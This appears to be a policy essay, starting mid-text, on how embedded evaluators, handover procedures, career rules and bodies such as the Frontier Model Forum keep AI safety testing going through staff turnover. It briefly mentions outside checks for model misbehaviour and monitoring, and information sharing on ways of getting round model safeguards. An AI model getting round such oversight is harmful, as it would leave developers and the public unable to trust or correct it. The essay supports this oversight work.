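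In Britain, Gal's dual role is well documented, but most other public evidence describes plans. The British agreements with Canada and the United States mention staff exchanges, but they do not show how many people moved, or whether any of them still deal with former colleagues at the other institute.

### An adviser inside China's disease-control agency

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid for an epidemiologist to work inside China's public health agency. The adviser helped train Chinese outbreak investigators, and so got to know many of the people who would hear of a new outbreak first. The post was joint in that it needed both governments, the US to pay for it and China to host it.

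Reuters reported in March 2020 that the last holder, Linda Quick, had left in July 2019 after learning that the US government would discontinue the post from September. The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared in China a few months later. Bao-Ping Zhu, who had held the post from 2007 to 2011, told Reuters that governments could have reacted much faster if an adviser had still been there. The CDC denied that losing the post had delayed its knowledge of the outbreak. It said it had begun planning the change well before the summer of 2019 because the Chinese programme had matured.

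Zhu's claim is plausible but impossible to check. Chinese officials were holding back information in the first weeks, and an adviser might have heard the news from friends or been shut out like everyone else. The CDC had an obvious interest in saying the cut did no harm. Reuters found that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017, so this post was only one of many links the agency had lost.

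It is clearer that Quick left because the post was ending, so her departure did not cause the break. The post had already outlasted Zhu and at least one change of holder, as a joint post is meant to, but it ended because of a decision by the government that funded it. A joint post lasts only while both sides keep providing their share, and good relationships between its holder and the host can't replace missing funding.

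### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. The risk then depends partly on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone.

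On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day.

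The details took longer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. In October, both companies were reportedly seeking significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had since become more open.

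Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, received company hardware, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what it removed.

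Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and says that talks with Hugging Face and others are at an early stage.

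METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. It says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, giving the reason that it could help other developers advance faster. The arrangement therefore produced substantive cooperation, but readers have to take much of the report on trust. They know about the redactions only because the terms let METR disclose them.

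OpenAI's programme started on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its terms differ from one evaluator to the next.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
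| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions | Transluce controls its report, with possible redactions, and can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

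OpenAI has not yet matched the access Anthropic gave METR. The best evidence is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce depends on OpenAI's goodwill for the pilot, so it had little reason to understate its access. Mother Jones makes the same criticism more sharply, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

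The list of approved contacts affects continuity as well as independence. An embedded team can keep working when one contact leaves because it can talk to many other people. If OpenAI approves each contact, it also decides who replaces one who leaves, so an assessor whose most candid source resigns may have to wait for OpenAI to approve another. Employees who haven't been approved can still approach Apollo's team, but the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

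The Associated Press reported in November that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The October terms partly answer this objection by limiting what Anthropic can do to a report. But Anthropic's promise not to veto findings doesn't oblige it to keep the people who produce them.

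According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't send its examiners home, because they have a legal right to be there.

If OpenAI lost interest, it could let the pilots run out and not arrange the next round, without having to cancel anything. Transluce's pilot should finish in January 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader assessment early that year but have not settled the details. Anthropic's open-ended arrangement is a little safer, because ending it would take a visible decision and METR could tell the public that it had lost access.

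Both programmes are also young enough to depend on the chief executives who announced them. Amodei and Altman made their pledges personally, during a summer and autumn of security incidents, and neither programme has yet had a change of leadership. METR's earlier work with Anthropic is slightly reassuring because it predates Amodei's essay. METR reviewed the company's risk reports several times from October 2025 and spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring in early 2026.

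### Capture and conflicts of interest

These designs work partly because people who work side by side tend to see things the same way. The same closeness can lead to capture, in which an evaluator starts to protect the organisation it should be examining. In David Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), prepared for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that capture can happen even in a short pilot.

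Financial dependence is the more familiar problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it easier for METR to risk annoying a developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace.

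Accenture, by contrast, will take payment directly from Anthropic for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet. Goodfire might have ended up with a similar conflict. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

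Friendships between evaluators and company staff are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an auditor with such ties would have to step aside. That rule may be too strict for a field in which most qualified people know each other, since applying it fully could leave few competent evaluators. Such ties are still a good reason to assign each company evaluators who have fewer ties to it, and to have a second organisation check some of the work.

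The companies and evaluators have adopted several safeguards:

- OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start.
- METR's embedded team keeps what it learns at Anthropic from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects.
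- Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee.
- Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how limits on access or publication affected their conclusions.

Some of these safeguards make departures more damaging. If only six people at METR are allowed to know what goes on inside Anthropic, METR can't replace one of them with a colleague who already knows the work. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's team in advance, so if someone resigned in the second week, finding and clearing a substitute could take up much of the six weeks. A reserve evaluator, screened by the company at the start and brought in only if needed, would reduce this problem without weakening the confidentiality rules.

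Fixed terms involve a similar trade-off. Moving evaluators to another company every year or two limits capture but throws away some of what they have learned. Staggered terms are a reasonable compromise, because somebody always remembers how the company works, but nobody stays indefinitely. (Whether returning staff gain or lose promotion prospects affects who volunteers.)

### Handover as a procedure

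Someone will still leave eventually, and the handover then has to pass on the reasons for past decisions, access to systems, introductions to people, and the habits that a successor can learn only by watching.

Preserving the history of a negotiation mostly means writing things down as they happen. A British official who kept a note in 2023 on why the institute stopped asking for model weights would have spared a successor from repeating the argument. The note should include what the other side refused and what it offered instead, because the final agreement rarely records either.

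Each handover needs a checklist of dates when access starts and ends. The successor's clearance and accounts should start before the predecessor's end. The predecessor's access should close on their last day so that it doesn't linger, a problem RUSI warned about. At UK AISI, a successor can't read the file until they are on the list of people cleared for a company's material.

Introducing a successor works better in a joint meeting than by email, because the other side can see that the person they trust trusts the newcomer. Ideally, the two should overlap for one complete test, which could take a month or more by UK AISI's timings. The successor could watch the first stage and run the next with the predecessor present. An overlap means paying two people for one job, and is impossible when someone leaves without warning, as Collin Burns did after four days. The records and the deputy therefore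 have to be in place before anybody gives notice.

Evidence on what happens without such preparation comes from open-source software, where volunteers often maintain programs that thousands of others use. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each project, it identified the small group of developers whose loss would leave most of the code without anybody who knew it well. In 315 projects, or 16%, all of these developers had left at some point. New core developers took over in 128 of those projects, so 41% survived.

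The researchers also surveyed people who had rescued projects. Most knew the project was at risk when they started contributing, and their main motive was that they used the software themselves. The two main obstacles were lack of time and getting permission to change the official code, which sometimes only the absent developers could grant. An AI evaluator whose accounts lapse when a predecessor resigns would be in the same position, which is a good argument for dealing with access first.

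The comparison is loose in other ways. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and change history, so a stranger can work out what the old developers did. AI testing is secret, and no volunteer will turn up to continue it, but an institute can appoint and pay a successor, which a volunteer project usually can't. The 41% is therefore not a forecast for AI cooperation. Some developers may also have left because their projects were finished or losing users, in which case the departures did not cause all the failures.

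The best evidence that a procedure itself helps comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every shift change. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a method called I-PASS with trainee doctors in the children's units of nine North American hospitals. The doctor going off duty describes how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor coming on duty then repeats back the main points. The programme also included training, written templates, and senior doctors who observed handovers and gave feedback.

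| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% less |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

The study covered 10,740 admissions but had no separate control group, so other changes over the same months might explain the fall in errors. But harm that no handover could have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general improvement in care or a change in the mix of patients a less likely explanation. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the new package was introduced. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and because the hospitals introduced the whole package together, the study can't show which part of it reduced errors.

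Hospital doctors hand over often enough to get good at it, and the incoming doctor can usually phone the colleague who has just gone home. A head of AI testing may hand over only once in three years, with a successor in one organisation and counterparts in another. I-PASS is used to pass on facts about a patient, whereas much of what a departing head of testing knows is about the people they work with. The study therefore supports structured records, and having the successor repeat them back, more strongly than it supports joint meetings or a long overlap.

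The method would still be easy to borrow. A departing tester could say which company's access is most at risk, summarise the history, list the tests under way, and explain what to do if a model arrives late or with its safeguards still on. The successor would repeat the main points, ideally with the company's contact in the room, so that the two sides could find any disagreement about what they had agreed before the tester left.

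## Pay, promotion and career rules

A handover works only if somebody wants the job, and that depends largely on what it pays, how long it lasts and what jobs it leads to. These factors therefore affect both the chance that a champion stays another year and the chance that a successor keeps the promise, the two probabilities that mattered in the repeated game.

Employers can change pay, the length of appointments, the credit people get for cooperative work, and the rules on moving between government and companies.

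### Pay

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered researchers £65,000 to £145,000 a year to try to break AI models' safeguards (*Misuse Red Team*). The US testing centre offered $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026, according to a copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. At $1.30 to the pound, the top British salary is about $189,000, close to the top US salary.

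Industry pays much more, though the available figure is only an estimate. A recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* says senior AI roles now reach $300,000 to $650,000, about 1.5 to 3.3 times the top of the American centre's range. She was describing the general market, not salaries advertised by frontier developers, and it is unclear whether her figures include shares.

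Shares could make the pay gap much wider. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large share packages that some of them could turn into cash within months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed listing on the stock market within a year or two. An engineer who expects a listing has a strong reason not to leave for a government job just before it.

The British institute gets around ordinary civil service pay by adding a "technical allowance". At its highest level, the allowance is £70,395 on top of a base salary of £74,605. The level below has the same base and a smaller allowance. This lets the institute compete for specialists, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, and a later government might find an allowance easier to cut than a salary. The American centre seems to have less freedom. A similar post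 in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, from December 2025, paid about 1% less than the February one, and the difference looks more like a general pay rise than a response to the market.

Besides pay, the British institute offers early access to unreleased models and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom presumably took a pay cut. But hiring people is easier than keeping them for years. Neither institute appears to publish its yearly staff turnover or where its leavers go, and frontier developers don't seem to publish this for their safety teams either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institutes are losing their champions because of low pay.

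Companies also lose staff to competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that well-known researchers were leaving Google DeepMind, some for OpenAI and Anthropic. Rival employers presumably also tempt the staff who deal with outside testers, though Fortune's examples don't include any. According to TechTarget, AI posts that once took two or three months to fill can now take four to six months or more. A testing institute with a vacancy that long could miss a model launch.

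### Length of appointment

NIST says in an advertisement for technical staff at the US testing centre that it can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It may also require a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. NIST set the same terms for a research scientist.

A centre without a permanent director could lose a good boundary spanner by default if nobody signs a form in time. However, the centre can hire directly, without ranking all the applicants, because the government accepts that there is a severe shortage of candidates. That should help it fill a vacancy quickly if it can find somebody willing.

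British contract terms are less clear. In December 2025, a job board labelled one UK AISI research post (AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*) as permanent, but job boards sometimes add such labels themselves. UK AISI has also offered early-career researchers six-month contracts. For comparison, The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, advertised a two-year post in 2026 at £70,179 to £85,000.

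Fixed terms attract people who would never commit to a career in government, and they let everyone prepare for a known departure date. They also cause staff hired at the same time to leave at the same time. If the American centre hired ten people in early 2025 on four-year terms, all ten would reach the limit in early 2029, just as a new president took office. Hiring some of them for two years and others for four would avoid this, but the centre would lose some good people sooner.

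### Officials who leave after an election

A permanent post doesn't guarantee that its holder will stay. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) studied how changes of president affect career officials rather than political appointees. They used the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, covering four presidential transitions, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*. They examined whether departures differed between the early years of an administration and other years, and between agencies whose outlook clashed with the new president's and other agencies.

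| Senior career executives | Share leaving per year |
|---|---|
| Normally | 8% |
| After an election, all agencies | 8.6% |
| After an election, agencies at odds with the president | 10.2% |

These rates come from Vanderbilt University (2017), where Lewis worked. NBER reports a larger overall rise for senior executives, 1.6 percentage points, so the two summaries probably compare different periods or groups. Lewis explains in Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year* (2017) that a new administration distrusts senior officials most and may sideline them, and that their experience gives them more job options elsewhere. Experienced AI testers have even better options than most.

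The effect is fairly small. If the rates in the table lasted three years, about 78 of every 100 senior executives would still be in government at the normal rate, compared with about 72 in an agency at odds with the president. In an earlier version of the study, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) stress that the civil service as a whole is stable, although they estimate that political factors raised senior turnover by 30.9% in some agencies over an administration's first three years. They also found some evidence that vacancies at the top encourage more junior executives to stay, in the hope of promotion. If so, losing a director may help an organisation keep the deputy, who often knows more about the daily work.

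These data end in 2011, and they show when officials leave, not whether their agencies then do worse work. Political appointees also turn over much faster than career staff. In the first 18 months of Trump's second term, 934 lower-ranking appointees left the government, compared with 432 under Biden, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*. Trump's figure is higher partly because he appointed more of them. A company whose only government contact is an appointee will probably need a new one fairly soon.

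### Staff whom a new government replaces

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) tests whether turnover itself harms the work. It compares Brazilian municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost the mayoral election with those where it narrowly won. A few votes could have reversed either result, so the two groups should have been otherwise alike.

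Brazilian mayors have unusual power over local schools. According to slides by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018), which cover the 2008 and 2012 elections, 60% of headteachers in municipal schools were political appointees and a third of teachers were on temporary contracts that the municipality controlled. When a new party took over, the share of headteachers replaced within a year rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of teachers replaced rose by 11 points. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, by the same researchers, reports that the share of new employees across the municipal workforce was 11 points higher after a change of party.

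*Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that test scores were about 0.08 standard deviations lower in the fourth grade and 0.05 lower in the eighth a year after the election. The loss is small for any one child, but it affected whole municipalities and is about a third of the gain from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes.

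Scores didn't fall in local schools that the mayor didn't control, so a general local problem, such as a weak economy, is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out new education policies, which would also have affected only the mayor's schools. School management also got worse after a change of party, but apparently not in schools that kept their headteacher. This suggests that replacing headteachers was the cause, though a new mayor may have kept the headteachers whose schools were running well.

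Akhtari and colleagues also cite a 2009 study that found a change of party had no effect on public services in American cities. They suggest that turnover does harm where politicians can replace the people who do the work. This is an argument for protecting the staff at an AI testing institute who run the tests and talk to company engineers, even if a new government chooses its own director. But protected staff can become entrenched and resist legitimate policy changes, so the protection should cover their jobs but not their preferred projects.

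### Credit for cooperative work

Secure jobs and good pay may keep people in place without rewarding them for cooperation. Colleagues who published papers may be promoted ahead of a tester who spent two years building a relationship with a developer. The British advertisement for safeguards researchers lists peer-reviewed publications and well-written code among its criteria, but not experience of working with outside partners. NIST does require "customer service", which covers dealings with organisations outside government, but this is a standard requirement for federal IT jobs. Neither institute appears to have published its criteria for promotion.

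The American armed forces once had the same problem on a much larger scale. Officers in "joint" posts work on staffs that serve all the armed forces, such as the Joint Staff in Washington or a regional command's headquarters. Each service ran its own promotions, so ambitious officers stayed close to their own service. In the mid-1980s the House Armed Services Committee concluded that most officers didn't want joint posts, that the services pressed officers in those posts to stay loyal to their own service, and that these officers left soon after learning the job.

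The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 addressed this in two ways. An officer had to complete a full tour in a joint post before becoming a brigadier general or the Navy's equivalent, though the Defense Secretary could waive this in some cases, for example for doctors, lawyers and scientific specialists. The services also had to meet promotion targets. As a group, officers on the Joint Staff were to be promoted at least as often as officers at their own service's headquarters, and officers in most other joint posts at least as often as their service's average.

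The two rules depend on each other. With only the condition, a service could have sent mediocre officers to joint posts and asked for waivers for its favourites. If there had been only the targets, it could have sent a few good officers for a few months. Under both rules, a service that kept its best officers out of joint posts would run short of candidates for general, and one that punished officers for taking those posts would have to explain its promotion figures to Congress.

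By most accounts, better officers began to take joint posts. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, credited the act with a dramatic improvement in the people sent to his headquarters. But his is only one account, and the act also gave regional commanders like him more authority, which would have made their staffs more attractive anyway. Researchers have no comparison group because the act applied to every service at once. Promotion rates don't help much either, because higher rates for joint officers could mean that the services sent better people, or that they promoted more of those they sent in order to meet the target.

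The act did less to ensure that officers were properly prepared. In a 2002 review, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Defense Department had filled more than a third of its most important joint posts with people who were not fully qualified joint specialists. Making a post a condition for promotion can attract talented applicants without ensuring that they are trained for the work.

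Congress has loosened the rule several times:

| Year of law | Change |
|---|---|
| 1986 | A full joint tour lasts three and a half years for officers below general |
| 1988 | Congress cuts this to three years |
| 2006 | Officers can also earn joint credit through shorter assignments, but future generals need a formal joint qualification |
| 2016 | The minimum tour falls to two years, and more kinds of work count as joint |

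The main reason was time. An officer who hopes to become a general also has to command units, attend staff colleges and work within their own service, and a long joint tour leaves less time for these. Shorter tours ease this, but officers then leave sooner after learning the job, which was one of the committee's original complaints.

Critics say that many officers do the minimum, collect the credential and return to their main careers. A promotion rule probably can't avoid this entirely, because it works by attracting people who would not otherwise come. It may still be better than the situation before 1986, when the joint staffs often got people who didn't want to be there and gained nothing from it. A reluctant but able officer still learns how the other services work, and knows whom to call twenty years later. The complaint is more serious where the work depends on trust built over years,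 as AI testing often does.

American intelligence agencies later introduced a similar rule for their civilian staff, so the idea can work outside the military. A testing institute would struggle to apply it because of its small size. Suppose the institute promotes four people a year to senior posts and requires each to have spent a year with a partner organisation. If its partners can host only two people a year, it must either leave two posts empty or waive the rule for two people. Letting several kinds of work count towards promotion, such as running a joint test or managing relations with one developer, would be more realistic than requiring a secondment.

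A government cannot easily write such a rule for promotion inside a private company, but a board could. The board might count successful outside tests when it decides a safety manager's bonus or promotion. At present, a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may lose money by helping a tester who finds a problem. If the board rewards managers for giving testers models on time, they could send restricted versions, so the outside evaluator should confirm that the access was good enough to find problems.

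### Moving between government and companies

Some of the best candidates for government testing jobs come from the companies they would test, and some will go back. This movement spreads knowledge and builds relationships, and a tester who joins a developer may become the institute's most useful contact there. It also creates suspicion, and Collin Burns reportedly lost his job at the American centre because of it.

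The suspicion has some basis in other fields. In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined private firms tended to pursue their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show how good they were.

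An AI developer might reward a tester for being lenient, as the patent results suggest, or hire the one who found the worst flaws, because it needs that skill itself. Hiring for skill seems more likely with technical staff. Rewarding leniency seems more likely with a director, who can influence what the institute publishes and when. Nobody appears to have studied this in AI.

Governments have three main ways to limit the danger, and each puts off different people.

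| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | Whom it deters most | Effect on continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Officials using their influence for a new employer | People who plan to return to industry | The leaver can't act as the company's contact for a time |
| Recusal | Officials favouring a former employer | Few people, as it costs them no money | The institute can't fully use the newcomer's best contacts |
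| Divestment of shares | Officials profiting from their own decisions | Company staff with large shareholdings | Little, once they have sold the shares |

American cooling-off rules mostly restrict whom former officials can contact, not where they can work. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year, and no former official may ever represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally handled. An exception allows them to pass on scientific or technical information under procedures the agency sets. This exception is valuable for AI testing because a former tester could still explain to the institute how a model's safeguards work. A complete ban on joining a developer would be much worse for recruitment, since a researcher might have to spend a year away from a field that changes every few months. Paying researchers during the ban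 would replace some of their lost income, but their skills would still become outdated.

Recusal burdens a small institute more than it burdens the recruit. Under federal ethics rules, new officials normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. A director who, like Burns, had recently worked at two of the companies the American centre tests might have had to leave many decisions about both to a deputy. A narrower rule could keep the newcomer out of decisions about test results and publication but allow technical conversations with former colleagues. A second person would then need to sign off on the results, because it isn't always clear whether someone is explaining a test or softening it.

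Selling conflicting investments removes the financial motive most thoroughly. NIST requires new technical staff at the centre to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of joining and then every year, so ethics officials can spot shares in companies the centre tests. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so they have to sell, step aside or get a waiver. Those who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains.

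Tax relief does not help with shares an employee has not yet earned. Suppose an engineer owns $1 million of a developer's shares outright and would receive another $1 million by staying two more years. To join the government, the engineer would have to sell the first million, give up the second and take a large pay cut. Shares in an unlisted company may also be hard to sell on time. A stock market listing would solve that problem, and might let some employees sell their shares and then take a government salary. A developer could also promise to hold a secondee's unearned shares until they return, but the secondee would then have a financial interest in the company while in government, which divestment is meant to remove.

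## Standing bodies with their own staff

Career rules help one organisation at a time. When organisations deal with each other directly, each pair needs its own contacts, so six companies have 15 relationships to maintain. If one person handles all of a company's outside dealings, that person's resignation leaves five of those relationships without a contact. If the six companies work through a joint office instead, they have only six relationships to maintain, and the resignation affects one.

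A standing body's staff, the secretariat, work for all its members. They keep records, so a new representative can look up what the members agreed and why. They also schedule meetings in advance, so talks continue by default, whereas informal talks end unless somebody arranges another round. When a representative leaves, the body's rules require the member organisation to appoint a replacement. If the chair rotates, members get used to handing over leadership on known dates. Members owe fees whoever leads them, so even a new chief executive who has never heard of the body has to decide whether to keep paying.

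The office is also a new weak point, because losing a director everybody relies on can damage all six relationships at once. A secretariat can only organise work that its members are willing to do. It needs enough money to hire people who understand the subject, the authority to ask members for things they would rather keep to themselves, and members who would lose something by ignoring it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

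Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Chris Meserole, previously at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, became its first executive director that October. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members' fees pay for the staff.

From the beginning, one of the Frontier Model Forum's tasks was to set up a secure way to share information about AI risks, and producing an agreement took 20 months. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum's staff spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers defining what members could share, and that all the member companies then signed. An advocate at one company could hardly have negotiated this agreement alone, because competitors' lawyers are unlikely to accept one company's draft.

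The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Members can tell each other about weaknesses in models, such as a new way of getting round safeguards; threats, such as who is attacking and how; and dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

Safety staff at the member companies changed a good deal while the Forum was negotiating this agreement. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left for Anthropic in May 2024, and several other safety researchers left OpenAI that year. OpenAI still signed in March 2025. This is mildly encouraging, but these people may have had little to do with the Forum. Losing the Forum's own director, who had been there almost from the start, during the negotiations would have been a harder test.

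By the four signs used earlier, the Frontier Model Forum clearly has staff and spends money on research. Its research fund announced new grants in December 2025. How much the members now share is harder for outsiders to check, because confidential warnings leave few public traces. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes a year of building the system, but an organisation's account of its own progress is weak evidence.

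The agreement is also voluntary, so it relies heavily on goodwill. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which involves formal notification. When a developer voluntarily briefs a government, for instance, the exchange may be informal and depend on what both sides find useful to discuss. The Forum has institutionalised the meetings, the legal terms and the secure channel, but whether a company uses that channel to admit an embarrassing flaw still depends on someone inside the company.

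### The network of government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes seems to have no budget or permanent staff apart from what its members lend it, and no treaty binds them. Governments agreed to create the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

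The International Network of AI Safety Institutes soon lost its first leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute when it hosted the network's first meeting, left within weeks of the change of president. Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 would include nobody from her institute. An informal group might have stopped meeting after these losses.

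The network's joint tests continued despite Kelly's departure and the new American policy, probably because Singapore and others had their own staff, money and reasons to continue. In the first test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested one of Meta's Llama models to see why different testers got different results from the same model. In 2025 members tested models in ten languages, and then tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute led much of this work.

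These tests were also relatively easy to sustain. Anyone could download the Llama model, so the institutes needed no help from a developer and no secret information from each other. Their success is weak evidence that the network could sustain a more sensitive exchange, such as warnings about an unreleased model.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a move towards comparable, rigorous methods. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from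 name*, emphasise the removal of "safety" from the name more.

The American centre had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, so the new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay. If so, it was a small concession, since the members had always spent much of their time on measurement. The change would matter more if members took the narrower name as a reason to stop discussing what developers should do when a test goes badly.

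Passing the coordination to Britain kept the network from depending on one government. But the coordinator, UK AISI, is a national institute with other work to do and no statutory basis. If a future British government cut its budget, the network could lose its coordinator and one of its strongest testers at once. A small secretariat funded by all ten members would separate those risks, though the members would have to agree on how to split the cost.

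### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it may be. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley Park summit, which Rishi Sunak hosted in November 2023. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full report, and some 30 countries nominated people to an advisory panel. The secretariat is at UK AISI.

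The report has already survived the loss of its political sponsor and its lead writers. Sunak lost office two months after the interim version came out, but his successors kept paying for the secretariat. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera led the writing of the first full report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the second, which still appeared in time for that year's summit. The British government wanted the report throughout, which limits what can be learned from its survival after Sunak left.

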